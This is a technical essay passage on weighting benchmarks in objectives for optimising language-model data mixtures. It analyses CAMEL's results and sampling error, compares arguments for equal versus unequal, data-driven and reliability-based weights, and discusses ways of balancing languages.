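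With CAMEL's scores, the standard error of the Balanced average is 0.0066. HumanEval accounts for 77% of the average's variance because it has so few problems for a weight of 0.15. The assumptions about test sizes matter little. The standard error is 0.0065 with C-Eval's larger set and 0.0073 with a common 500-problem subset of MATH.

The error of a difference between two models depends on how similar their answers are. If the answers were unrelated, the error would be √2 times as large, or 0.0094. But both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller gives the formula

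SE_diff² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation

If two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference equals that of a single score. This agrees with a rule of thumb that Wang derived from comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. By this rule, CAMEL's lead over SODM is about 0.7 standard errors, and it would have to be about 0.013 to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. On HumanEval alone, CAMEL and SODM differ by three points, and Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by about eight for the difference to be significant.

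The models in this experiment may be more alike than Wang's typical pairs, particularly if they share the first stage of training and differ only in the last 20 billion tokens. But a margin of 0.005 would be significant only if their answers had a correlation of about 0.93. Averaging several answers to each problem would be an easier way to increase precision. In Wang's worked example for HumanEval, this reduces the smallest detectable difference from eight points to between two and four.

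The larger gaps are better supported. CAMEL beats the human-designed mixture by more than five standard errors, the size-agnostic method by 2.7 and DML by about two. CAMEL also leads SODM on all three specialised objectives, by 0.003 to 0.008. This adds some support, but less than three separate experiments would, because the objectives reuse the same seven tests.

None of these figures accounts for random variation between training runs. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on identical data, changing only the random starting values. Averaged over the course of training, the standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points on HumanEval and 0.6 on MMLU. Applying the Balanced weights to their figures for the six tests they share with CAMEL, and treating the tests as independent, gives a standard deviation of about 0.0026 for the weighted average and 0.0037 for the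 difference between two runs. This is only a rough guide, because those models were much weaker than the 55-billion-parameter one, scoring 12% on HumanEval, but the estimated difference is close to the size of the margin.

Chance also affects the measure of influence in the earlier table. *Signal and Noise* (2025) judges benchmarks by comparing the spread of scores between models (the signal) with the fluctuation of a score during training (the noise). A similar comparison here uses sampling error as the noise. If all five mixtures produced models equally good at programming, HumanEval scores would still typically spread over about 0.06, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between models. The observed spread is 0.098. On MATH, chance would typically produce a spread of 0.011, and the observed spread is 0.074. MATH's influence on the ranking therefore reflects real differences between the mixtures,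 but much of HumanEval's could be noise.

### The same scores under other weights

The next table applies five sets of weights to the scores of the mixtures that each method chose for the Balanced objective. The figures in brackets are the published scores of the mixtures that the same methods chose for the Math, Code and Knowledge objectives.

| Method | Equal | Balanced | Math | Code | Knowledge |
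|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 0.536 | 0.532 | 0.504 (0.497) | 0.529 (0.528) | 0.571 (0.565) |
| SODM | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.504 (0.494) | 0.521 (0.520) | 0.561 (0.559) |
| DML | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.494 (0.479) | 0.505 (0.500) | 0.564 (0.550) |
| Size-agnostic | 0.517 | 0.514 | 0.483 (0.448) | 0.512 (0.497) | 0.553 (0.551) |
| Human-designed | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.462 | 0.484 | 0.550 |

Equal weights of 1/7 produce the same ranking of the five mixtures as the Balanced weights, so the reasoning behind the Balanced weights made no difference to the ranking for this set.

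CAMEL also ranks first under the Code and Knowledge weights, although the order below it changes. Under the Math weights, SODM ties CAMEL after rounding and leads by 0.0009 before rounding, because MATH is the test on which SODM most outperforms CAMEL. A smaller change, moving 0.085 of weight from HumanEval to MATH in the Balanced objective, would also remove CAMEL's lead. Dropping HumanEval and scaling up the other weights would leave the two methods 0.0004 apart.

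The bracketed figures are more surprising. A mixture chosen to maximise the Math objective should score at least as well on it as a mixture chosen for something else. In symbols, where A is the objective and r* the best mixture for the weights in brackets,

A(r*(w_math); w_math) ≥ A(r*(w_balanced); w_math)

This is true by definition if r* really is the best mixture. Yet with the Math weights, CAMEL's Balanced mixture scores 0.504 and its Math mixture scores 0.497. For Knowledge, the figures are 0.571 and 0.565. For Code, they are 0.529 and 0.528, a difference that rounding could explain. The other three methods show the same pattern, so the Balanced mixture scores higher than the specialised one in all twelve comparisons.

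Several explanations are possible, and the published figures aren't enough to choose between them. The paper does not state whether the two sets of results share one setting. Li and colleagues fitted their formulas with several compute budgets, so the specialised mixtures may come from a smaller budget or from runs that differed in some other way. Four unrelated methods show the same pattern, which makes such a difference fairly likely. If the settings were the same, sampling error could explain CAMEL's shortfalls, which are about one standard error or less, but not easily the size-agnostic method's shortfall of 0.035 on Math. Prediction error is another possible explanation, because a specialised objective may push the search further from the reference mixture, where the formula is less reliable.

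Whatever the cause, the specialised results show that CAMEL did better than the other methods at each target, but not that changing the weights from Balanced to Math made the model better at mathematics. Testing that would require scoring the Balanced mixture with the Math weights in the same setting.

### The held-out check

Li and colleagues also tested the mixtures on seven benchmarks outside the objective: ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, CMMLU, TriviaQA, CMATH, MBPP and MGSM. CAMEL's mixture was competitive on each and had the highest average. They conclude that the method "does not overfit the proxy objectives" and finds mixtures that generalise across tasks.

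The check is useful because it rules out the crudest failure, in which a mixture helps only with the exact questions in the suite. But most of the held-out tests closely resemble targeted ones. AI2 created ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge by dividing a single collection of 7,787 questions by difficulty. MGSM is even closer to its source, since it consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated by hand into ten languages, according to *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. CMMLU is a Chinese test modeled on MMLU and resembles C-Eval, which is in the objective. MBPP, like HumanEval, asks for short Python programs, and CMATH contains elementary-school mathematics problems in Chinese.

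The remaining two benchmarks are HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Neither closely resembles a benchmark in the objective, so they are the best evidence in the set on whether the gains extend to other abilities. An average over all seven gives these two benchmarks two sevenths of the weight and gives five sevenths to the ones that do resemble benchmarks in the objective. A mixture could therefore have the highest held-out average mainly because it improved the targeted skills, even if it did not improve other abilities.

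The held-out average also has sampling error, and treating every question as independent understates it. MGSM's 2,500 questions are translations of 250 problems, and a problem that is hard in Bengali is usually hard in Swahili as well. Miller therefore treats the questions as 250 clusters. Using real results from Anthropic's models, he finds a standard error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when the clustering is ignored.

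## Arguments for equal and unequal weights

Li and colleagues explained their Balanced weights in one paragraph, and equal weights would have ranked their five mixtures in the same order. When the weights change which data is chosen, a developer needs better reasons for them. Researchers who build indices of well-being have argued for decades about how to justify weights, and most of their arguments also apply to benchmarks.

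### What kind of reason a weight can have

Decancq and Lugo sort the usual methods for setting weights into three classes. Normative weights come from value judgements, as when experts divide 100 points among the dimensions of an index. Data-driven weights come from the scores alone, for instance from how strongly they vary together. Hybrid weights combine the scores with information about what people value, such as survey answers. If nobody's opinions change, a change in one country's life expectancy alters the data-driven weights but not the normative ones.

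Data-driven weights face a problem that David Hume described in the 18th century, which is that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. The scores of a swarm of proxy models can show that mixtures differ more on HumanEval than on MMLU, but not that a point on HumanEval is worth more. Normative weights avoid this problem, but they are always somebody's judgement, and people disagree. Decancq and Lugo cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual value judgements into a collective one meets a certain set of reasonable conditions. Whoever sets the weights for a widely used model will therefore impose some people's priorities on others.

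Hybrid weights only partly resolve the dilemma, because someone still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Decancq and Lugo conclude that any weights should ultimately be judged by whether the trade-offs they imply are reasonable. They class equal weights as normative, so equal weights should be judged the same way.

### Neutrality

The most common argument for equal weights is that the developer has no reason to think one test matters more than another, and treating them differently would require a reason. Decancq and Lugo quote researchers who studied ten kinds of hardship and would have liked to weight them by importance to legislators and the public, but wrote that "we have no reliable basis for doing this".

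This argument rests on ignorance about importance, so it doesn't settle whether benchmarks, questions, abilities or something else should get equal weight. In a suite of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval, equal weights per benchmark give HumanEval a third of the total. Equal weights per question give it about 1%, because it has 164 problems and the other two tests have more than 15,000 questions between them. Equal weights per ability give it half if MMLU and ARC-Challenge both count as knowledge. Weights could also be equal per subject, and MMLU alone covers 57 subjects according to *OLMES* (2024), a standard for running language model evaluations. Equal weights per language would require tests in other languages, since all three are in English.

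The choice of tests also favors some skills over others. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small experiments predict the best pretraining data, judged datasets mainly by the plain average of ten multiple-choice tests from OLMES. Five of the ten are commonsense tests and none tests mathematics or programming, so commonsense gets half the weight and those two skills get none. This may be sensible for small models, which can't yet do much mathematics or programming.

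A defender of equal weights can reply that neutrality applies only once the developer has a list of abilities. A developer who wants a model to be good at knowledge, mathematics and code, and has no view on which matters more, can reasonably give each a third of the weight. This is a better argument because the list is open to criticism. *Olmo 3* offers a practical way to draw up such a list. It groups tests to match the level at which developers change the data, because they can add data for code in general but rarely aim at a single coding test. It first clustered tests that ranked 70 existing models similarly, then moved a few by hand. When optimising the mixture, however, it averaged over tasks and not over these groups. Few developers are as ignorant as the argument for equal weights requires, since most know something about what the model is for.

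### Robustness

A second defence has experimental support. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting an outcome from several scores, such as predicting students' grades from aptitude tests and personality ratings. A "proper" linear model uses weights fitted to the outcome by regression, while an "improper" one uses any other weights, including equal ones. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome. Two of the five studies it reports used the same 90 students, so they share a row.

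| Outcome | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases | Fitted weights, on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Fitted weights always do at least as well as equal weights on the cases used to fit them. On new cases, equal weights did better in both groups of students. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per score before its weights beat equal ones. The patients' data had 11 scores and about 78 cases per score, which would explain why fitted weights did better there.

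Equal weights do so well because weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated scores with the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are swapped.

The argument for equal weights, when applied to benchmarks, is that a developer has too little data to find the ideal weights and that equal weights will come close to them anyway. The first premise is well supported, since the 54 proxy models that Chen and colleagues would recommend for 17 data sources provide only about one case per weight on a suite of 52 tasks. The second premise depends on conditions that Dawes states, and benchmarks meet only some of them.

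Equal weighting requires knowing the direction of each score, which is clear for accuracy because higher is better. The scores should also be standardised, and Dawes calls equal weighting of incomparable scores without this step "nonsensical". Accuracies share a unit, but their spreads differ widely, and most suites average them without standardising them.

The correlations between scores are a more serious problem, because the flat maximum holds only if they are not negative. For the two sums above, with a correlation of ρ between X and Y, the correlation between the sums is

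(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

This gives 0.96 for ρ = 0.7, 0.50 for ρ = −0.5, and zero for ρ = −0.8. Scores are more likely to move in opposite directions across mixtures, as coding and commonsense did in Poolside's experiment, than across finished models. Robustness is therefore weakest when the developer has to trade one score against another.

Above all, each of Dawes's studies had an outcome against which he could check the predictions. A benchmark suite usually has none, because nobody has a separate measurement of general capability, so the claim that equal weights predict "nearly as well" can't be tested. Dawes did consider cases where no outcome is available, such as an admissions committee that wants to predict professional success 20 years ahead. He suggests that the committee add up the relevant scores anyway, because it knows which ones matter and in which direction. But he was comparing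 simple sums with people's unaided judgement of each applicant, which doesn't show that equal weights are better than other weights.

A developer could fit the weights to an outcome, such as users' ratings of finished models, but someone would still have to decide which outcome matters, because the fitted weights can depend on it. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for different languages, fitted weights for four kinds of resource to model performance on five tasks. The weight was spread over text corpora, benchmarks, models and parallel translations for machine translation, but went mostly to benchmarks and models for question answering.

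### Domination by large tests

If a developer pools all the questions in a suite, each test's weight is proportional to its length. A test may be long only because its questions were easy to collect, which is no reason to give it more weight. The developer should therefore average scores within each test, then across tests. In a suite of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HumanEval, this reduces MMLU's weight from 91% to a third.

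Equal weighting provides this protection but increases sampling error. If a model gets about half the questions right on each test, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for the pooled score and 1.4 points for the equal-weight average, because 164 programming problems carry a third of the weight in that average. Pooling would be better if every question measured the same ability, so the case for equal weights per test assumes that the tests measure different things.

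That assumption often fails. When it does, a group of similar tests can dominate even with equal weights, which limit only the influence of a long test. The suite that Chen and colleagues used, for example, has 18 versions of MBPP. To prevent this, a developer also has to limit the total weight of each ability, for instance by making related tests share a single weight.

### Transparency and tuning after the fact

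A developer who is free to choose weights after seeing the results can try several sets and report the one that favours a preferred mixture. As an example of how much weights can change a ranking, Decancq and Lugo cite researchers who compared the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas on measures such as climate, health and security. By varying the weights, the researchers could put any of 134 areas first and any of 150 last, and 59 areas could come either first or last. Equal weights remove the developer's freedom to choose, and anyone can recompute the result.

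But a developer can also drop a test, split it or rescale its scores, which can have the same effect as changing the weights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, also warns that composite indices are less transparent than they look, because readers see the weights but not the trade-offs, which also depend on the scales.

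Fixing the objective before seeing any results prevents tuning, and unequal weights can be fixed in advance just as well as equal ones. Equal weights have a smaller advantage because they are an obvious default, whereas outsiders can't easily check when a developer settled on weights of 0.17 and 0.23. This makes equal weights a good baseline. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates organisations on how efficiently they use AI tokens, calculates an equal-weight score first. It argues that if a more sophisticated method ranks the organisations almost identically, its added complexity is hard to justify.

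*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a rating of language models for financial work, uses equal weights in its main results for a similar reason. The gap between the frontier models and an open-weight baseline is so large that no plausible weights would reverse it. This is a good defence of that comparison, but the order of models with closer scores could depend on the weights.

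### Purpose and expert judgement

The argument for unequal weights is that, for most purposes, a point on one test matters more than a point on another. A company that sells coding models, for example, loses more from a drop on a coding test than from an equal drop on a commonsense test. The economists Chowdhury and Squire, quoted by Decancq and Lugo, describe equal weighting as "obviously convenient but also universally considered to be wrong".

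When the same two economists asked development researchers around the world to rate the components of the Human Development Index from zero to ten, the average weights were not statistically different from equal weights. This supports equal weights less than it seems to, because if some experts put health first and others education, their average can be close to equal even if none of them wants equal weights.

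There are two standard ways to get weights from experts. In budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the dimensions. One European index of active citizenship used the median answers of 27 experts. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare the dimensions in pairs, stating which is more important and by how much, and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Both methods give unrepresentative weights if the panel of experts is unrepresentative.

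They also ask about importance, whereas the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between points on two tests. An expert may consider general knowledge very important and still not want to give up three points of coding for one more point of it, especially if the model already knows enough. It is better to ask directly how many points on the commonsense test the expert would give up for one more point on the coding test. If the answer is two, the weights are 2/3 for coding and 1/3 for commonsense. For a suite of n tests, n − 1 such answers are enough, and further answers serve as a check. Someone who values one coding point at two commonsense points, and one commonsense point at one mathematics point, should value one coding point at two mathematics points. If they say one instead, no set of weights fits their answers, and they need to revise at least one of them.

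This method still relies on somebody's judgement, but it gives other people something specific to disagree with. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a critical review, similarly argues that getting weights from the people affected makes the trade-offs explicit and strengthens legitimacy.

### Real usage

Developers can also weight each test in proportion to the share of user requests it represents. The argument is that a model should be good at the tasks people bring to it, and records of requests show what those tasks are. This is a hybrid method if one takes the requests as evidence of what people value. Some suites already include usage data. *Olmo 3*, for example, measures loss on the difficult tokens in WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT.

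However, the number of requests is a poor measure of their value. Suppose 60% of requests are for rewriting a short text and 10% are for finding an error in a program. Weights based on these shares would count rewriting six times as much as debugging. If a successful debugging session is worth ten times as much to the user as a successful rewrite, debugging should count more, by a ratio of ten to six. Each weight should be proportional to the share of requests multiplied by the value of one more success, but the records contain only the shares.

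People also stop asking for things that a model does badly, so weights based on past requests tend to favour its current strengths. A language may have few requests only because the model performs poorly in it. A developer can partly correct for this by asking people what they would use a better model for. With that correction, usage is probably better evidence of users' needs than the guesses of a few experts, at least for a model with a wide range of users.

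### Weights from the statistics of the scores

Some researchers prefer to calculate weights from the scores, which seems more objective. The best-known method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between candidates, with the sum of the squared weights fixed at one, and uses those weights for the index. According to the 2026 review of well-being indices, this answers "what varies most?" rather than "what matters most?".

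Decancq and Lugo report that researchers often choose principal component analysis because they worry about counting the same thing twice. Yet its first component can make double counting worse. Suppose that a suite has two coding tests with a correlation of 0.7 and a Chinese test that is uncorrelated with both, all standardised. Because the two coding tests are correlated with each other, the first component gives them equal weights and the Chinese test a weight of zero.

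If coding and commonsense scores have a correlation of −0.6 across mixtures, the first principal component gives them weights with opposite signs, so a mixture would rank higher for doing worse on one of them. According to the review, the method is reasonable within a group of indicators that should move together. Translations of the same coding test might form such a group, but a whole benchmark suite does not.

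Another method, CRITIC, does the opposite and gives redundant tests less weight. In its usual form, a test's weight is proportional to the spread of its scores multiplied by the sum of (1 − correlation) over the other tests. If the three tests in the example have the same spread, the coding tests get 28% each and the Chinese test gets 43%. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates 158 benchmarks on three qualities and uses CRITIC to weight the qualities, which get nearly equal weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%. However, a test can have a low correlation with the others because its scores are mostly noise, and CRITIC would then give it more weight.

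Data-driven weights can depend more on the choice of method than on the data. In *Optimizing data-driven weights in multidimensional indexes*, Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme (2025) used different methods to calculate weights for ten dimensions of well-being from the same European survey, with life satisfaction as the outcome. Health got 10.4% of the weight from a method based on rank correlations, 21.5% from a linear regression and 46.9% from a Bayesian network, which models how the variables influence each other. Education got 10%, 0.7% and 0%, respectively. Ceriani and colleagues prefer the network because it includes indirect effects, and they argue that data-driven weights are better for someone with no prior view of what matters. But that person would still have to choose a method, and here the choice determines whether education gets any weight.

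### Weights by reliability

A more practical proposal is to give more weight to benchmarks that distinguish models reliably. *Signal and Noise* measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, and the noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (saved versions from the end of training), each divided by the mean score. Benchmarks with a higher ratio were better guides for choosing between datasets. Across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as larger ones.

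The researchers recommend removing noisy parts of tests and choosing better measures. They do not suggest using the ratios as weights. The next table uses their figures for models with a billion parameters and a suite of four tests to show what would happen if a developer set weights in proportion to the ratios.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Weight | Ratio, bits per byte | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
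| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68% | 61.8 | 32% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 24% | 35.9 | 19% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 5% | 88.6 | 46% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 3% | 7.0 | 4% |

With the usual scores, factual recall gets most of the weight and the two mathematics tests share 8%, because models of this size can solve hardly any of the mathematics problems. If the developer switches to bits per byte, mathematics gets half the weight because it is easier to measure, even though its importance hasn't changed.

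Reliability weights are correct when several tests measure the same ability and their errors are independent. Weighting each test by the inverse of its error variance then gives the most precise estimate of that ability. This could justify unequal weights among several coding tests, but not between coding and trivia. A developer also has good reason to discount a gain on a noisy test, since part of it may be luck. But more measurement can reduce the noise. Averaging each model's scores over several checkpoints, for example, raised the share of correct decisions based on a 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%. A low weight would keep the ability neglected even after the noise was reduced.

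Removing noisy parts of a test has a similar drawback. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and agreed with larger models 2.6% more often, but it gives the other 41 subjects zero weight. The researchers suggest that low ratios may indicate flawed questions. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence that the method mainly removes bad questions.

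Two decisions in *Olmo 3* show the difference between a bad test and a noisy one. The researchers removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one, so their scores were a poor measure of ability. They also excluded CruxEval, which asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, from the coding average because its scores were noisy. This gave the skill it measures no weight in the average for a reason unrelated to its value, although the researchers describe that skill as "relevant and unique".

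### Accepting a range of weights

Since none of these arguments gives exact weights, a developer can decline to choose a single set. Decancq and Lugo describe accepting every set of weights within some range and ranking one candidate above another only if it scores higher under all of them. This leaves some pairs unranked.

Suppose a developer is comparing mixtures P and Q from the earlier example with a third mixture, R, using weight w for mathematics and 1 − w for Chinese.

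| Mixture | Mathematics | Chinese | Average, w = 0.3 | Average, w = 0.6 | Average, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.548 | 0.536 | 0.528 |
| R | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.559 | 0.568 | 0.574 |

R has the highest average for every w between 1/7 and 5/7. If the people involved agree only that mathematics should count for between 30% and 60%, they can choose R without settling the exact weight. They could not rank P and Q, whose order reverses at w = 3/7. If some of them would accept a weight as high as 80%, R still beats Q throughout the range, but the choice between R and P depends on the weight.

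To find out whether two models keep the same order across a range of weights, it's enough to check the ends of the range, because the difference between their weighted averages changes in a straight line as the weights change. With more than two tests, it's enough to check the corners of the range. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run an online store, includes a check of this kind. Its score combines business results, reliability and continuity with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The researchers recalculated it with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and with business results alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped fifth and sixth. Any two models in the same order under all three sets of weights are also in that order under any mix of those sets.

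CAMEL's lead over SODM fails a fairly mild version of the test, in which each of the seven Balanced weights can change by up to 0.05 in either direction. The least favourable weights within that range reduce the lead to about zero.

Some choices need no agreement on weights. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose a new type of bullet in the 1970s, when policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders. Two researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that the city council and all other parties accepted. It stopped attackers more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, so it was better under any weights. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but they mattered only for choosing among the eight bullets that no other bullet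 beat on both stopping power and risk of harm. A developer may likewise find a mixture that does better than the current recipe on some tests and no worse on the others.

At the other extreme, one can score each candidate with the weights that suit it best. *The Token Efficiency Index* uses this method, called "benefit of the doubt", to score organisations. For each organisation, it finds the most favourable weights under which no organisation scores above 1. In the example, P, Q and R would all get the same top score, because each has the highest average for some value of w. The method can help a developer discard mixtures that are never best, but not choose between the rest.

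The width of the range is also a value judgement, though people who would never agree on a single weight such as 0.43 may agree on "between 0.3 and 0.6". A wider range leaves more pairs of mixtures unranked, especially when gains on one test come with losses on another. At w = 0.6, R leads P by only 0.008, which could be chance on tests of ordinary size, so the developer should require a lead larger than the likely sampling error throughout the range. If no mixture has such a lead, the developer can keep the current recipe, try to narrow the range by asking about specific trade-offs, or use the fitted regressions to look for a mixture that does better across the range.

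## Balancing languages in the objective

Li and colleagues gave C-Eval and ARC-Challenge the same weight to balance Chinese and English. Balance can mean at least four things: giving every language the same weight, weighting each language by its number of speakers, aiming for equal scores in every language, or aiming for equal improvement over the current model. These goals conflict and can lead to different training data.

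### Four meanings, four mixtures

Suppose a developer has three equally hard tests, each in a different language, and the languages have 1 billion, 100 million and 10 million speakers. The table gives invented scores for the current recipe and four new mixtures.

| Mixture | 1,000m speakers | 100m speakers | 10m speakers | Equal-weight average | Speaker-weighted average | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
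| Current | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50.0 | 67.8 | 40 |
| 1 | 76 | 50 | 30 | 52.0 | 73.2 | 46 |
| 2 | 68 | 57 | 39 | 54.7 | 66.7 | 29 |
| 3 | 48 | 47 | 46 | 47.0 | 47.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 72 | 52 | 32 | 52.0 | 69.8 | 40 |

Mixture 1 has the highest average when languages are weighted by number of speakers, although only the largest language improves. Mixture 2 has the highest average when languages are weighted equally, although it makes the model worse for 90% of speakers. Mixture 3 has the smallest gap between languages, mainly because the largest language loses 22 points. Mixture 4 improves every language by two points but is not the best by any of these three measures.

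Equal weights and speaker weights fit directly into the formula for the objective. The other two goals concern how scores are distributed across languages, which a weighted average does not measure. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's losses across languages. A model that is equally bad in every language meets this definition, so it is useful only alongside a requirement on the level of the scores.

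Losses are also hard to compare between languages. Computers usually store an English letter in one byte and a Thai character in three. A model that is equally uncertain about each character in both languages therefore has three times as many bits per byte in English. Loss per token has a similar problem. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a training dataset in more than 1,000 languages, reports that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models produces 1.31 tokens per English word and 3.51 per Telugu word.

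Whether two languages improve equally also depends on the scale. A rise from 70 to 72 removes one error in 15, while a rise from 30 to 32 removes one in 35. Averaging the improvements with equal weights ranks mixtures in the same order as averaging their scores, because every mixture is compared with the same current scores. Improvement becomes a separate goal only when the developer considers how the gains are distributed across languages, for instance by choosing the mixture whose smallest gain is largest.

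### Weighting by speakers

A developer doesn't have to choose between equal weights and speaker weights, because one formula covers both and everything in between. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, used it to estimate how well language technology serves the world:

M_τ = Σ_l d_l · u_l, where d_l = n_l^τ / Σ_k n_k^τ

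Here n_l is the number of speakers of language l, and u_l is the technology's "utility" in that language, meaning its performance divided by the best possible performance. The "demand" d_l is the weight. The exponent τ determines how much the number of speakers matters. The weights for the three example languages are as follows.

| τ | 1,000m speakers | 100m speakers | 10m speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
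| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The weight of one language relative to another is the ratio of their speaker counts raised to the power τ. With τ = 1, a one-point gain in the largest language offsets a 100-point loss in the smallest, so the smallest hardly matters. With τ = 0.5, it offsets a 10-point loss, and with τ = 0, a one-point loss. In the earlier table, mixture 1 ranks first when τ is above about 0.2, and mixture 2 ranks first when it is lower.

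The argument for τ = 1 is that every person should count equally. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, chose it for this reason. The argument for τ = 0 is that languages matter in themselves, or that their speakers have a claim to usable technology however few they are. An exponent in between is a compromise, and it can favour languages that have many speakers but poor technology. When Blasi and colleagues looked for the languages where better technology would raise the measure most, intermediate values favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. τ = 1 favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already served fairly well, and values near zero favoured very small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

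The number of speakers is only a rough measure of demand. Many people speak several languages and may prefer to use a model in one of them, and some languages have far more internet users than others with as many speakers. A developer with better data can instead use the expected number of users for each language in the same formula.

Where no theoretical maximum exists, Blasi and colleagues calculate each language's utility by dividing its performance by that of the best language. This is harmless in a survey of existing systems, but in an objective, improving the best language would leave its utility at 1 and lower every other language's. The search could therefore raise the objective by making the best language worse. Dividing by a fixed number avoids this.

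The other difficulty is that most languages have no test. The question-answering benchmarks in the study covered 17 of about 6,500 languages. If all languages had equal weight, 99.7% of the weight would belong to languages without a test. In practice a developer has to give those languages a weight of zero. The study also found that the number of research papers about a language follows the economic output of its speakers more closely than the number of speakers. If tests follow the same pattern, a suite that includes every available test will favour the languages of rich countries.

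*GlobalBench* (2023) reports the same measure alongside a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when performance is the same in all languages and 1 when only one language has any support. Reporting the two numbers separately keeps a higher average from hiding a wider gap.

### The average language and the worst-off one

In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) ask how to choose between two models when each is better in at least one language. They found that researchers usually chose the model with the higher unweighted average, a rule Choudhury and Deshpande call utilitarian. They came across no work that used a weighted average, "presumably because weights are difficult to determine and justify".

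As an alternative, they propose choosing the model with the highest minimum score, following the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. The two rules often select different models. The table shows the average and minimum scores across languages for two models, XLM-R and MMTE, on three tasks from XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests.

| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R minimum | MMTE average | MMTE minimum |
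|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Recognising names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

XLM-R has the higher average on all three tasks, and MMTE has the higher minimum. For part-of-speech tagging, choosing MMTE lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the minimum by 27 points, which most people would accept. For name recognition, it lowers the average by 7.1 points and raises the minimum from 1.3 to 3.9, and both minimums are too low to be useful. The worst-off rule chooses MMTE in both cases because it ignores lower scores in the other languages.

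Choudhury and Deshpande derive the rule from more basic principles, one of which explains why it is so strict. Under this principle, if two models differ in only two languages, the one with the narrower gap ranks higher, provided that its lower score is above the other model's lower score. Scores of 31 and 50 therefore rank above scores of 30 and 90. Another principle requires the ranking to stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order, which rules out averages. A developer who would rather have 30 and 90 can reject the rule without being inconsistent. The rule can also be justified because it gives the best guaranteed result for someone who doesn't know which weights will turn out to be right.

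The choice of rule can also change the choice of training data. In one experiment that Choudhury and Deshpande discuss, researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model on labelled examples in a single language and tested it in many. Training on Spanish, Greek or Turkish gave the highest average scores, but training on Swahili, the language in which the model usually scored lowest, gave the highest minimum score.

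A rule that uses only the lowest score depends heavily on the reliability of the test that produced it. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore recommend first examining languages with unusually high or low scores, and leaving some out if their tests are unreliable. This is sensible, but it again requires a judgement about which languages count.

### Why one test cannot stand for a language

All four kinds of balance assume that a benchmark score represents how good a model is in a language, and that assumption can be weak. In the CAMEL experiment, all five mixtures scored higher on C-Eval than on ARC-Challenge, but the tests differ in subject and difficulty, so this doesn't mean the models were better at Chinese than at English. For the same reason, equal scores would not show equal ability, and a one-point gain on each would not be equal improvement. A developer who weights the two benchmarks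 equally is therefore trading Chinese exam questions against English science questions, rather than balancing the two languages in general.

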